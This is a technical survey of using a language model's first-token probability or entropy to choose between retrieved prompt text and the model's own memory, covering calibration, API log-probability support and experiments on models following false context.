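# First-token confidence as a switch between the prompt and a language model's own knowledge

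## What the first token's probability measures, and how it can switch between prompt and memory

A language model continues text one small piece, or token, at a time. When it answers a question, it can draw on its own knowledge or on the prompt. Its own knowledge, also called memory or parametric knowledge, comes from training on a very large body of text and is stored in the model's numerical parameters. The prompt may contain documents or facts supplied by a user, a developer or a search system. When the two sources disagree, one possible way to choose between them is to use the probability of the answer's first token, which the model computes anyway.

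When asked "What is the capital of Australia?" with no other text, almost any current model answers Canberra. This is its closed-book answer. If the question follows an encyclopedia entry from before 1927, when the federal parliament still met in Melbourne, the model may well answer Melbourne. The entry is the supplied text, and because it gives a different answer from the closed-book one, this is a conflicting question. With an up-to-date entry, both would give Canberra, and the question would be a consistent one.

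Memory is right in this case, but it can also be wrong. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A model whose training data ends between those dates will give an outdated answer, perhaps with high confidence, and a recent news story in the prompt would correct it. Always following the prompt would therefore give the wrong answer for Australia, while always following memory would give the wrong one for Kazakhstan. A switch is a rule that uses some signal to choose between the two answers for each question.

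### From scores to a probability

Models handle text in tokens, which are short strings of characters: often a whole common word, sometimes a fragment of a rarer one. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically many tens of thousands. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{z_j}}$$

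Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $V$ is the vocabulary. *JET* (2026) scores candidate answers this way, with the full vocabulary in the denominator. Some papers don't include the full vocabulary, and this difference matters later.

If "Canberra" has a logit of 5, "Sydney" 4 and "Melbourne" 2, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore, the exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4. These add up to 210.4, so the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (rounding pushes the total slightly over 1). If "Canberra" stays at 5 and the other two drop to 1 and 0, the probabilities become about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. The probability of "Canberra" rises even though its logit is unchanged, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Each extra point of logit multiplies a token's odds against another token by $e$, about 2.7, which is why probabilities close to 1 are so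 common.

The largest of these probabilities, 0.71 in one case and 0.98 in the other, is the maximum softmax probability. Here, "first-token confidence" means the maximum softmax probability at the first token of the answer, unless a passage names another measure. Before today's language models existed, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used this probability to detect likely mistakes by image, text and speech classifiers, and offered it as a simple baseline for others to improve on.

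Many experiments use a close relative, entropy, which takes in the whole distribution and not just its peak:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The two distributions above have entropies of about 0.714 and 0.129. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, turn it into a confidence score between 0 and 1. They keep the 100 most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

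$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln K}, \qquad K = 100.$$

With three tokens in place of a hundred, the worked examples would score about 0.35 and 0.88.

The maximum probability and the entropy usually move together, but not always. If the top token has probability 0.5 and a single rival has the other half, the entropy is 0.69. If the other half is spread evenly over fifty tokens, the entropy rises to 2.65, but the maximum probability is still 0.5. The first case looks like a contest between two answers, quite possibly one from memory and one from the prompt, and the maximum probability doesn't distinguish it from general uncertainty. Results for entropy are therefore good evidence about the maximum probability, but the exact numbers don't carry over.

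### Two ways for a confidence score to be good

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are right, so about 80% of the answers with confidence near 0.8 should be correct. Ranking is a separate property, usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Halving every score changes the calibration but not the AUROC, because the scores stay in the same order.

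Softmax probabilities have tended to be better for ranking answers than for estimating the chance that an answer is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier of handwritten digits that got only 1.69% of its test images wrong. Its maximum probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97, but still averaged 86% on the wrong answers. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, its "prediction confidence" was 91%.

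The digit classifier was overconfident, but a model can also be underconfident. *Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 exam questions with ten options each and recorded the probability of each option letter. The maximum probability averaged 0.554 on right answers and 0.249 on wrong ones, a clear separation. The model was right 60.7% of the time, but weighting those two averages by the shares of right and wrong answers gives an overall confidence of only about 0.43.

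A switch first needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, because no threshold can work well if the score doesn't separate them. A threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% accuracy unless someone has checked it on the same model with the same style of prompt. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a high value doesn't guarantee a good result at the one in use.

### Why the first token, and where to find it

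The argument for looking at the first token is that it largely determines the rest of the answer. If a model splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", almost all the uncertainty is in "Can", because "berra" is then nearly certain. Gabriel and Wang describe the first answer token, at least in short factual answers, as the model's earliest commitment to a name, an entity or a value. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, turn this idea into a "First-Token Confidence Hypothesis", which holds that a concentrated distribution at the first token is an early proxy for confidence in the whole output. They add that uncertainty at the first token tends to grow as generation continues.

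An average over the whole answer mixes that one informative token with many near-certain ones. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the mean entropy per token was close to zero for both right and wrong answers across five datasets. This fits the argument against averaging, but it doesn't prove that the first token would have done better, because small models might assign high probability to wrong answers from the first token onward.

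First-token confidence also takes little compute. The model produces the distribution over the first token in a single forward pass over the prompt, before it writes anything. The main alternative is to sample several answers and see how far they agree. In Gabriel and Wang's comparison, that required one ordinary answer, ten sampled ones and a second model to judge which of them meant the same thing.

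All of this assumes that the model's first token is the first token of the answer. Replies often begin with something else, such as "The" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a label like "Answer:", or the markers a chat format puts before the model's turn. Gabriel and Wang skip white space, punctuation and such prefixes, and measure at the first token with content. This filter does little when the answer comes inside a full sentence. In the Canberra example, it would measure at "capital", which may have a probability near 1 even when the probability of "Canberra" is much lower.

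This can seriously distort the results of multiple-choice tests. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish replies that open with other words ("I believe the answer is A") from replies whose first word only looks like a choice ("A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article). The standard method hides the problem because it compares the option letters only with one another. Suppose the model gives 0.97 to "I", 0.02 to "A" and 0.01 to "B". Rescaled over the two letters, "A" gets 0.67, even though the model had only a 3% chance of starting with either letter. Measured over the full vocabulary, "A" would stay at 0.02, which would reveal the problem.

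The remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model, with a fixed phrase such as "The correct option is:", and measure the probabilities for the next token. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, this raised the score of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 33.9% to 72.1%. Across all the tests, the same model gained about 26 points on average, while Ministral-8B, which presumably already put the letter first more often, gained 1.8. Asking for the format in the prompt was less reliable. On MMLU, it helped Gemma-2-9B almost as much but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's score by seven points. The fixed phrase also improved calibration. For an open question, the equivalent would be to begin the reply with "The capital of Australia is".

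When a model reasons before it answers, the first token may be unrelated to the answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Forcing the model to open with less likely tokens barely changed the share of correct solutions. The high probability means that the model has a settled way of starting a solution, so a switch that used it to measure certainty about the result would be very unreliable.

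Even when the token is in the right place, its probability can misrepresent the model's confidence in an answer. Qwen3-8B has different tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it, so the probability of one answer may be split between two tokens. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the larger of the two probabilities. "USA", "America" and "the United States" also divide the probability of a single answer, and the maximum then understates the model's certainty. When different answers share a first token, the maximum can overstate it. A model can give "New" a probability of 95% while New York and New Orleans are about equally likely. If the supplied text favours one city and the model's memory favours the other, first-token confidence does not show the conflict.

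How often the first token fails to begin the answer depends heavily on the model. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built GRACE, a benchmark that holds a question fixed and varies the supplied facts, which can be right, missing, wrong, or a mix of right and wrong. Their prompt for this measurement ended with "Answer:", which should encourage an immediate answer about as much as any prompt can. They counted a reply as starting with the answer if its first line had at most five words. With Llama-3.1-8B, the first generated token began the answer in only 52% to 59% of records, depending on the state of the facts. The other replies opened with a sentence such as "There is no information ...". With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the first token began a name in 674 of 675 question pairs.

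So the same code, run on the same questions, measures confidence in an answer for nearly every Qwen reply but for little more than half of the Llama replies. In the rest, it measures the probability of an opening word such as "There". A high value in those cases may mean the model is confident that it has no answer to give, but a switch would treat it as confidence in an answer. Anyone building such a switch should probably read a few hundred raw replies before looking at any confidence scores.

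### Two switches that point in opposite directions

A system can use first-token confidence to choose between the supplied text and the model's memory in two ways, which are easy to confuse. High confidence favours memory if the system measures it before adding the text to the prompt, but favours the text if the system measures it afterwards.

The closed-book switch starts from the bare question:

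- If closed-book confidence is at or above the threshold, keep the closed-book answer.
- Otherwise, use the answer from the supplied text.

The with-text switch starts from the question together with the text:

- If with-text confidence is at or above the threshold, keep the answer from the supplied text.
- Otherwise, fall back on the closed-book answer.

Either switch "fires" when it sets aside the answer from the supplied text and uses the model's own knowledge. Some invented numbers, with a threshold of 0.8 for both, show how the rules differ:

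| Question and supplied text | Closed-book answer | Answer with text | Closed-book switch gives | With-text switch gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, old entry, model wavers | Canberra, 0.95 | Melbourne, 0.55 | Canberra (right) | Canberra (right) |
| Australia, old entry, model copies it | Canberra, 0.95 | Melbourne, 0.97 | Canberra (right) | Melbourne (wrong) |
| Kazakhstan, recent news story | Nur-Sultan, 0.90 | Astana, 0.97 | Nur-Sultan (wrong) | Astana (right) |
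| Obscure mayor, correct but muddled document | a wrong guess, 0.30 | the right name, 0.60 | the right name | the wrong guess |

The closed-book switch measures confidence without the document, so its value is the same whether the document is a careful reference work or a joke. The rule therefore assumes that when the model is confident from memory, its memory is more reliable than the prompt. That assumption fails when the relevant facts have changed since training. The with-text switch does take the document into account, but it detects a bad document only if the document lowers the model's confidence, and a clear, fluent falsehood may not. It also assumes that memory is the better source when the model is unsure of its answer from the document. The example of the obscure mayor makes this doubtful, because a model that struggles with a document on some subject may know even less without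 it.

Chen and colleagues built something close to the closed-book switch for classification and multiple-choice tasks. Their prompt contains worked examples but no retrieved documents. If an uncertainty score at the first token is below a threshold, the system keeps the model's answer. Otherwise, it retrieves documents and asks again. This roughly halved the amount of retrieval, and average accuracy was 5.75% higher than with retrieval on every question. Only the closed-book form of the switch can save retrieval this way, because it can measure uncertainty before searching for documents. However, their rule decides whether to retrieve documents, not which of two conflicting answers to believe, so the result is stronger evidence that first-token uncertainty is a useful signal than that it can be used to choose between the prompt and the model's memory.

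They also warn that a model can be confident merely because a label was common in its training data. Their score multiplies the entropy by $(1 - P_{\text{prior}})^2$, where $P_{\text{prior}}$ is how common the predicted label is, and then takes a logarithm. At an entropy of 0.5, a label with a prior of 0.6 scores about −1.10 and one with a prior of 0.05 scores about −0.35, so the rare label is more likely to trigger retrieval. That makes sense if the model makes most of its mistakes on rare labels, but it doesn't help catch confident wrong guesses at common labels, which are part of what they warn about.

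*First Token Probability Guided RAG for Telecom Question Answering* (2025) uses the with-text form. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and putting them in the prompt.) When the documents are insufficient, the most likely option may not have an overwhelming probability, so the system responds to a low value by adjusting the documents rather than falling back on memory. Measuring the probability this way takes no extra run, since the model has to answer with the text anyway. A with-text switch needs a separate run on the bare question only when it switches to memory, while a closed-book switch needs one every time.

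### Which models provide the number

Both switches need token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get all of them. Hosted models return fewer, usually as log-probabilities, which are natural logarithms, so −0.349 means a probability of 0.71. DeepSeek's interface returned the top 20 in Sun's experiment. Pham and Tran's Qwen server returned the top 100, which held 97% to 98% of the probability. Those 100 are enough to find the maximum but slightly incomplete for calculating the entropy.

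OpenAI's interface has a request option for log-probabilities, and OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists the fields that come back: the token, its log-probability and a set of top alternatives. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the option whenever a model's reasoning effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they can't provide log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have that setting, but developers who reach them through AI SDK, a popular third-party library, may still not get log-probabilities. AI SDK's *OpenAI* page treats them as unsupported for GPT-6 and later models, and the library removes the option from the request.

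Log-probability support was inconsistent in the slightly older GPT-5 models. In tests reported in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the written token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. A later request to GPT-5.4 for twenty alternatives succeeded. The written token's log-probability gives the maximum softmax probability if the model always writes its most likely token, but entropy can't be calculated without the alternatives.

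*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer who posts as J_Kvt later found that those two models returned none, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that the omission was intended for the whole 3.X series. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface listed the log-probability option as "ignored".

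First-token confidence thus works mainly with open-weight models and with hosted models that answer without reasoning first. With many of the strongest commercial systems, developers can judge confidence only from the text of the answer, including hedging words such as "probably".

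## First-token confidence on questions answered from memory alone

The closed-book switch can work only if the model's confidence is higher when its memory is right than when it is wrong. In the most direct test of this, Gabriel and Wang asked three models factual questions with no supplied text and measured how well several confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

Their score is based on entropy, not the maximum probability, and it can be high even when two tokens have similar probabilities. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and another has 0.4, the score is about 0.85. A threshold tuned on one measure therefore shouldn't be reused for the other.

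### One token against ten samples

Gabriel and Wang drew 1,000 questions from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works that are often obscure, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia. They gave the same questions to instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B. They told the models to answer in as few words as possible, without explanations, so the first token probably begins the answer. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded each answer against a list of accepted ones.

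First-token confidence was compared with two other kinds of score, stated confidence and agreement. For stated confidence, the model read its own answer in a new prompt and gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. For agreement, the model answered each question ten more times with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.7, and the score was the share of those answers that matched the original. One version compared only the first word. Another, semantic agreement, used a separate model to group answers with the same meaning. The table gives the AUROC of each score and the share of questions each model got right.

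| Questions and model | Share right | Stated confidence | First-word agreement | Semantic agreement | First-token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama | 27% | 0.632 | 0.840 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA, Mistral | 25% | 0.701 | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 19% | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 64% | 0.614 | 0.752 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 62% | 0.696 | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
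| TriviaQA, Qwen | 52% | 0.774 | 0.725 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| Mean | 42% | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, first-token confidence scores the right one higher about 82% of the time. It does better on PopQA (0.875) than on TriviaQA (0.764). To test whether its lead over semantic agreement was stable, Gabriel and Wang randomly resampled the questions 1,000 times and recalculated the gap. The lead was statistically significant in three of the six cases: Mistral on PopQA, and Qwen on both sets. They therefore claim only that first-token confidence matches semantic agreement. Even a tie would be a good result for a switch, because first-token confidence requires generating only about one-eleventh as much text.

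The gap between first-token confidence and first-word agreement is more surprising, since both depend only on how the answer begins. The share of samples with the same first word estimates that word's probability, so it is the closest measure in the study to the maximum probability. But the estimate is very rough. Ten samples allow only eleven possible scores, so many questions tie. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 also exaggerates the probability of the most likely word. If two first words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it raises the first to about 0.88, and all ten samples agree more than a quarter of the time. This noise probably explains much of the gap, so the 0.752 shouldn't count against the maximum probability itself, which Gabriel and Wang did not test.

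They also checked whether first-token confidence and semantic agreement carry the same information. The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.67, which leaves room for them to disagree on individual questions. But combining them in a formula raised the AUROC over first-token confidence alone by only 0.021 on average and 0.045 at most, so most of the information about correctness in the ten samples was already present in the first token.

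Answer length was another possible explanation, because wrong answers tend to be longer. In *U-Space* (2026), output length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.68 to 0.70 on three newer models, on a mix of trivia, mathematics and exam questions, so a confidence score that only tracked length could seem to predict errors fairly well. In Gabriel and Wang's data, the correlation between confidence and length ran from −0.11 to −0.25. After they controlled for whether the answer was right, it nearly vanished in four of the six cases but stayed near −0.18 for Llama and Mistral on TriviaQA. Length therefore has some influence in those two cases, but far too little to account for the main result.

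### The maximum probability and the effect of the prompt

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the maximum first-token probability predicts correctness. Qwen3.5-9B answered 3,000 short factual questions, always writing its most likely token. The probability of the first token predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.812, against 0.806 for an average over the whole answer. This suggests that looking at the first token alone loses little, though its advantage over averaging is tiny. The result is also close to Gabriel and Wang's 0.820 for entropy, which suggests that the simpler measure works about as well on questions of this kind. The two figures can't show which measure is better, because the questions, model and grading all differ.

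The prompt matters much more than the choice between those two measures. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They calculated the probability of each answer, averaged over its tokens, after different prompts. The mean AUROC was 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, but 0.568, not much better than guessing, after the bare question. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so token probability did better than stated confidence after the original prompt and worse after the bare question. With the original prompt, using only the first token changed the gap between token probability and stated confidence by an average of just 0.026.

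Most of the difference came from the instruction to give a short answer and nothing else. Adding it to the plain question raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Gabriel and Wang used a similar instruction and measured confidence on the same prompt that produced the answer, so their result comes from favourable conditions. A system that sends the model only the plain question and reads off a probability may do much worse.

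The level of confidence shifted even more than the ranking. The same answers had an average probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. With the original prompt, the average probability exceeded the models' accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and question set. A threshold of 0.8 would almost never keep the model's own answer after the bare question but would often keep it after the original prompt.

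### Larger models and longer answers

Gabriel and Wang tested no model above 8 billion parameters. Yeom and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion, although their comparison across sizes appears to use the whole-answer average rather than the first token. Llama-3.1 scored 0.740 at 8 billion parameters and 0.719 at 70 billion. Qwen fell further, from 0.806 at 9 billion to 0.705 at 72 billion, but the larger Qwen belongs to an older generation, so size may not be the cause. Token probability still carries information in these larger models, but there is no sign that it improves with size and some sign that it gets slightly worse.

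Stated confidence, by contrast, may work better in current large models than in small ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to give a probability with each answer to 99 TriviaQA questions. The AUROC was 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, far above the 0.700 that Gabriel and Wang found with small models. Agreement among three extra samples reached only 0.790 and 0.765. The two models made just 17 errors between them, so these figures are imprecise, and Meyer and colleagues didn't measure token probabilities. Still, the poor results for stated confidence in small models look like weak evidence about current large ones. Thresholds on stated confidence are also sensitive to wording. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for a probability, between 4% and 9%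 of the answers crossed the 0.8 threshold.

First-token confidence is more clearly limited on longer answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and video. It found that scores based on single tokens lost the advantage they had on short answers, because whether a long answer is right depends much less on any one token. It also found that low temperatures sharpen the probabilities so much that entropy is close to zero almost everywhere, and that a separate measurement at a temperature of 1 was more informative. When a system runs at a low temperature, the usefulness of its logged first-token confidence therefore depends on which probabilities the software returns.

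### Errors the model makes with confidence

With an AUROC of 0.82, many wrong answers still score higher than right ones. Gabriel and Wang warn that their score will not reliably detect falsehoods that the model considers highly probable. These are also the most harmful errors for a closed-book switch, as in the Kazakhstan example.

Models can make such errors even when they have the relevant knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected questions that each model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then asked the same questions through other ordinary prompts that led it into errors. Between 9% and 43% of those errors came with high certainty, which a confidence threshold can't detect as a warning sign. Taking extra samples doesn't solve this either. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all three extra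 samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

First-token confidence also fails to reveal some errors because a right and a wrong answer can share a first token, as New York and New Orleans do. Yeom and colleagues counted the errors in which the model gave at least 20% probability to tokens that could begin the correct answer and then wrote one of them. These made up about 12% of errors for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 37% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Even when Qwen3.5-9B gave such tokens a probability of 80% or more, about 31% of its answers counted as wrong.

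Some of the confident answers marked wrong were probably right. Yeom and colleagues graded by matching text against lists of accepted answers, which rejects correct answers in unexpected forms. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand the 26 answers that a similar method had marked wrong and found that seven were correct. A confident, correct answer that is marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. The true share of hidden errors is therefore likely to be lower than 31%, but only very widespread grading mistakes could account for all of it.

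In a smaller group of errors, the model gave at least 20% probability to the right answer's opening tokens but wrote a different token. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong token rose with size, from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest. It stayed near 0.3 in models without instruction tuning. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes large models more decisive whether they are right or wrong. These errors are less dangerous for a switch with a high threshold, because the wrong token cannot have a probability above 0.8 when the right answer has at least 20%.

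### From ranking answers to choosing a source

Even a perfect ranking of closed-book answers would leave out the reliability of the supplied text. Let $m$ be the chance that the model's memory is right, given its confidence, and $t$ the chance that the answer from the text is right. If the two make errors independently, then on a conflicting question where one of them is right, the odds in favour of memory are

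$$\frac{m(1-t)}{t(1-m)}.$$

Memory is more likely to be right than the text exactly when $m$ is greater than $t$. Suppose the model is confident and $m$ is 0.75. If the text is right 90% of the time, the odds are three to one against memory, so the switch should choose the text despite the high confidence. If the text is right half the time, the odds are three to one in favour of memory, so the switch should choose memory. The same confidence score should therefore lead to opposite choices depending on how reliable the text is, and a higher AUROC would not change that.

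Chen and colleagues' system retrieves extra material only when the first token is uncertain. The material consists of similar sentences with their correct labels, not documents that state facts. With Qwen2.5-7B, plain first-token entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.743 over six datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 on news topics (R8) to 0.52 on a five-level sentiment scale (SST5), where entropy was nearly useless and the system retrieved material for 95% of the inputs. Their adjustment for common labels raised the average by only about 0.013.

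The 5.75-point advantage over constant retrieval comes almost entirely from one dataset, CB, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Constant retrieval cut accuracy on CB to 48%, while the selective system retrieved for only 16% of the inputs and scored 82%. These scores are consistent with 27 and 46 correct answers on a test set of 56 examples. On the other five datasets, constant retrieval averaged 77.2% and selective retrieval 77.3%. Selective retrieval avoided a large loss where the retrieved material was harmful and saved computation elsewhere, but it hardly improved accuracy where the material was useful.

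Results from two other models support this reading. With Qwen2.5-14B, selective retrieval led by only 0.3 points. With Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues report an average of 73.8% for constant retrieval and 76.0% for their system. But the six individual results for constant retrieval average 77.2%, so constant retrieval was more accurate than their system on that model.

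## Whether models already follow the prompt less when they are surer of their own answer

An outside switch adds little if a model already follows a document when it is unsure of its closed-book answer and keeps that answer when it is sure. The switch would then mostly repeat the model's own choice while using extra computation. Models do behave this way to some extent, but the effect is much easier to see when their own earlier answer is also in the conversation.

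### A false sentence, before and after the model has answered

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question was paired with a confident false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The models first answered the question alone. In a second run, the false sentence came just before the question. In a third, the conversation opened with the question and the model's own closed-book answer, and then the user wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and asked again. Jeripity Venkata also ran a follow-up on 100 of the questions, with instructions on which source to use. The experiments took 9,970 calls in total.

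The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The least-known and best-known facts are the bottom and top thirds when ranked by monthly Wikipedia page views for the question's subject.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Same, least-known facts | Same, best-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
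| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

With the sentence alone, Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted almost everything, however well known the fact was. Once their own answers were in the conversation, they resisted more, mainly on well-known facts. Jeripity Venkata fitted this with a logistic regression:

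$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \ln(v+1)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model follows the sentence and $v$ is the number of page views. The coefficient $\beta$ ranged from −0.38 to −0.50 across the five models. With Claude's value of −0.39, a tenfold rise in page views multiplies the odds of following by about 0.41, so a 90% chance would fall to about 79%.

Not every model fits this pattern. Llama resisted the prompt on well-known facts even without answering first, following the lone sentence 94.7% of the time on the least-known facts and 72.0% on the best-known. Gemini hardly resisted at all, and its coefficient is no longer significant if answers that match neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge count as a separate outcome. DeepSeek gave such answers about a quarter of the time in the two-turn conversation, so its low rate of following the prompt is not entirely due to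 answering from memory.

Every sentence in this experiment was false, so following it was always a mistake. But the models' closed-book answers were right only 40% to 62% of the time, so keeping them was often a mistake too. The experiment also can't show whether a model drops its own answer for the text's when the text is right, as it should in the Kazakhstan example.

An explicit instruction affected Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini far more than a first answer did. All five models adopted the document's answer essentially every time when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, those three still followed the document 6% to 12% of the time, Llama about half the time and DeepSeek 71% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) also found signs that models keep using a text after being told to rely on their own knowledge. A switch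 that selects the model's own knowledge should therefore take the answer from a run without the text. Telling the model to ignore text left in the prompt would work fairly well with Claude but badly with DeepSeek.

### What a first answer adds

Unlike the lone sentence, the two-turn conversation contained the model's own answer and the words "New source disagrees", which could have acted as a warning. A one-turn version, which told the model "You said" followed by its answer, left GPT-5.5 at 98.2% and Claude at 94.2%. That version removed both the second turn and the warning, so it doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

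A model can be much less likely to follow the same opposing advice when it can see its own first answer. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it invented advice to choose the other latitude, attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Gemma's first answer was either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx", and the rest of the prompt was nearly the same. Gemma switched 85.0% of the time when its answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible.

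The reason is less clear. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that answering first makes the model's trained knowledge compete openly with the text. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest a tendency to stay consistent, which is less useful. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. It was about as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, where the model had nothing to recall from training. Seeing its own answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21, although the answer contained no new evidence.

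Other work fits the second account. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open-weight models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found a pull towards earlier answers in all 22 models tested, and found that deleting a single direction from each model's internal activity could remove it.

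The popularity effect may not support the first account, because it could also appear if a plain habit of consistency applied equally to both kinds of fact. A model that follows the text 99% of the time has almost no room to show a difference between famous and obscure facts. If a visible first answer lowers the odds of following the text by the same factor for every fact, differences that were too small to notice become visible. Answering first may therefore reveal the influence of certainty without creating it, while also biasing the model towards whatever it happened to say.

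### From popularity to measured certainty

Jeripity Venkata used page views as a proxy for a model's certainty and did not measure token probabilities. This relies on the assumption that a model has seen well-known facts more often and stored them more firmly.

Models don't consistently follow the prompt less when their own knowledge is likely to be stronger. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 open-weight models false statements about world capitals and tested whether they kept to memory more for countries that are mentioned often. Seventeen did, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. One possible reason is that models trained on far more text store even rare facts firmly, so frequency no longer separates strong memories from weak ones. The wording of the question mattered more than frequency, changing the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage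 points.

Popularity also doesn't measure how often a fact changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that models more readily adopted the prompt's answer for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly, and that how often a fact changes predicted this better than its popularity did. Users would want nearly the reverse, because changing facts most need correction from a recent document. Jeripity Venkata tried a similar measure, the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found no effect. However, PopQA contains mostly stable facts, for which edits are weak evidence of whether the answer has changed.

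Experiments that measure certainty directly find the same general link. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, an early example from 2024, measured memory strength by how much a model's answers varied when a question was reworded, and found that memory strength strongly predicted resistance to outside evidence. ClashEval found a similar link using closed-book token probabilities.

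Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, sampled each model's answer to a multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and computed the entropy of the choices. They then let the model choose from a shorter list of options, suggested a different, wrong option and counted how often it switched. Averaged over seven models, the switching rate on economics questions was 10.1% when all the samples had agreed and 37.6% when they had not. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.5% and 21.9%. On medical diagnosis, the average rates were closer, at 29.0% and 39.6%, and those for GPT-5.4 were nearly the same, at 16.6% and 18.1%. So models switched less often when they were more certain, but even a model that had given the same answer in every sample sometimes switched when a wrong option was merely suggested.

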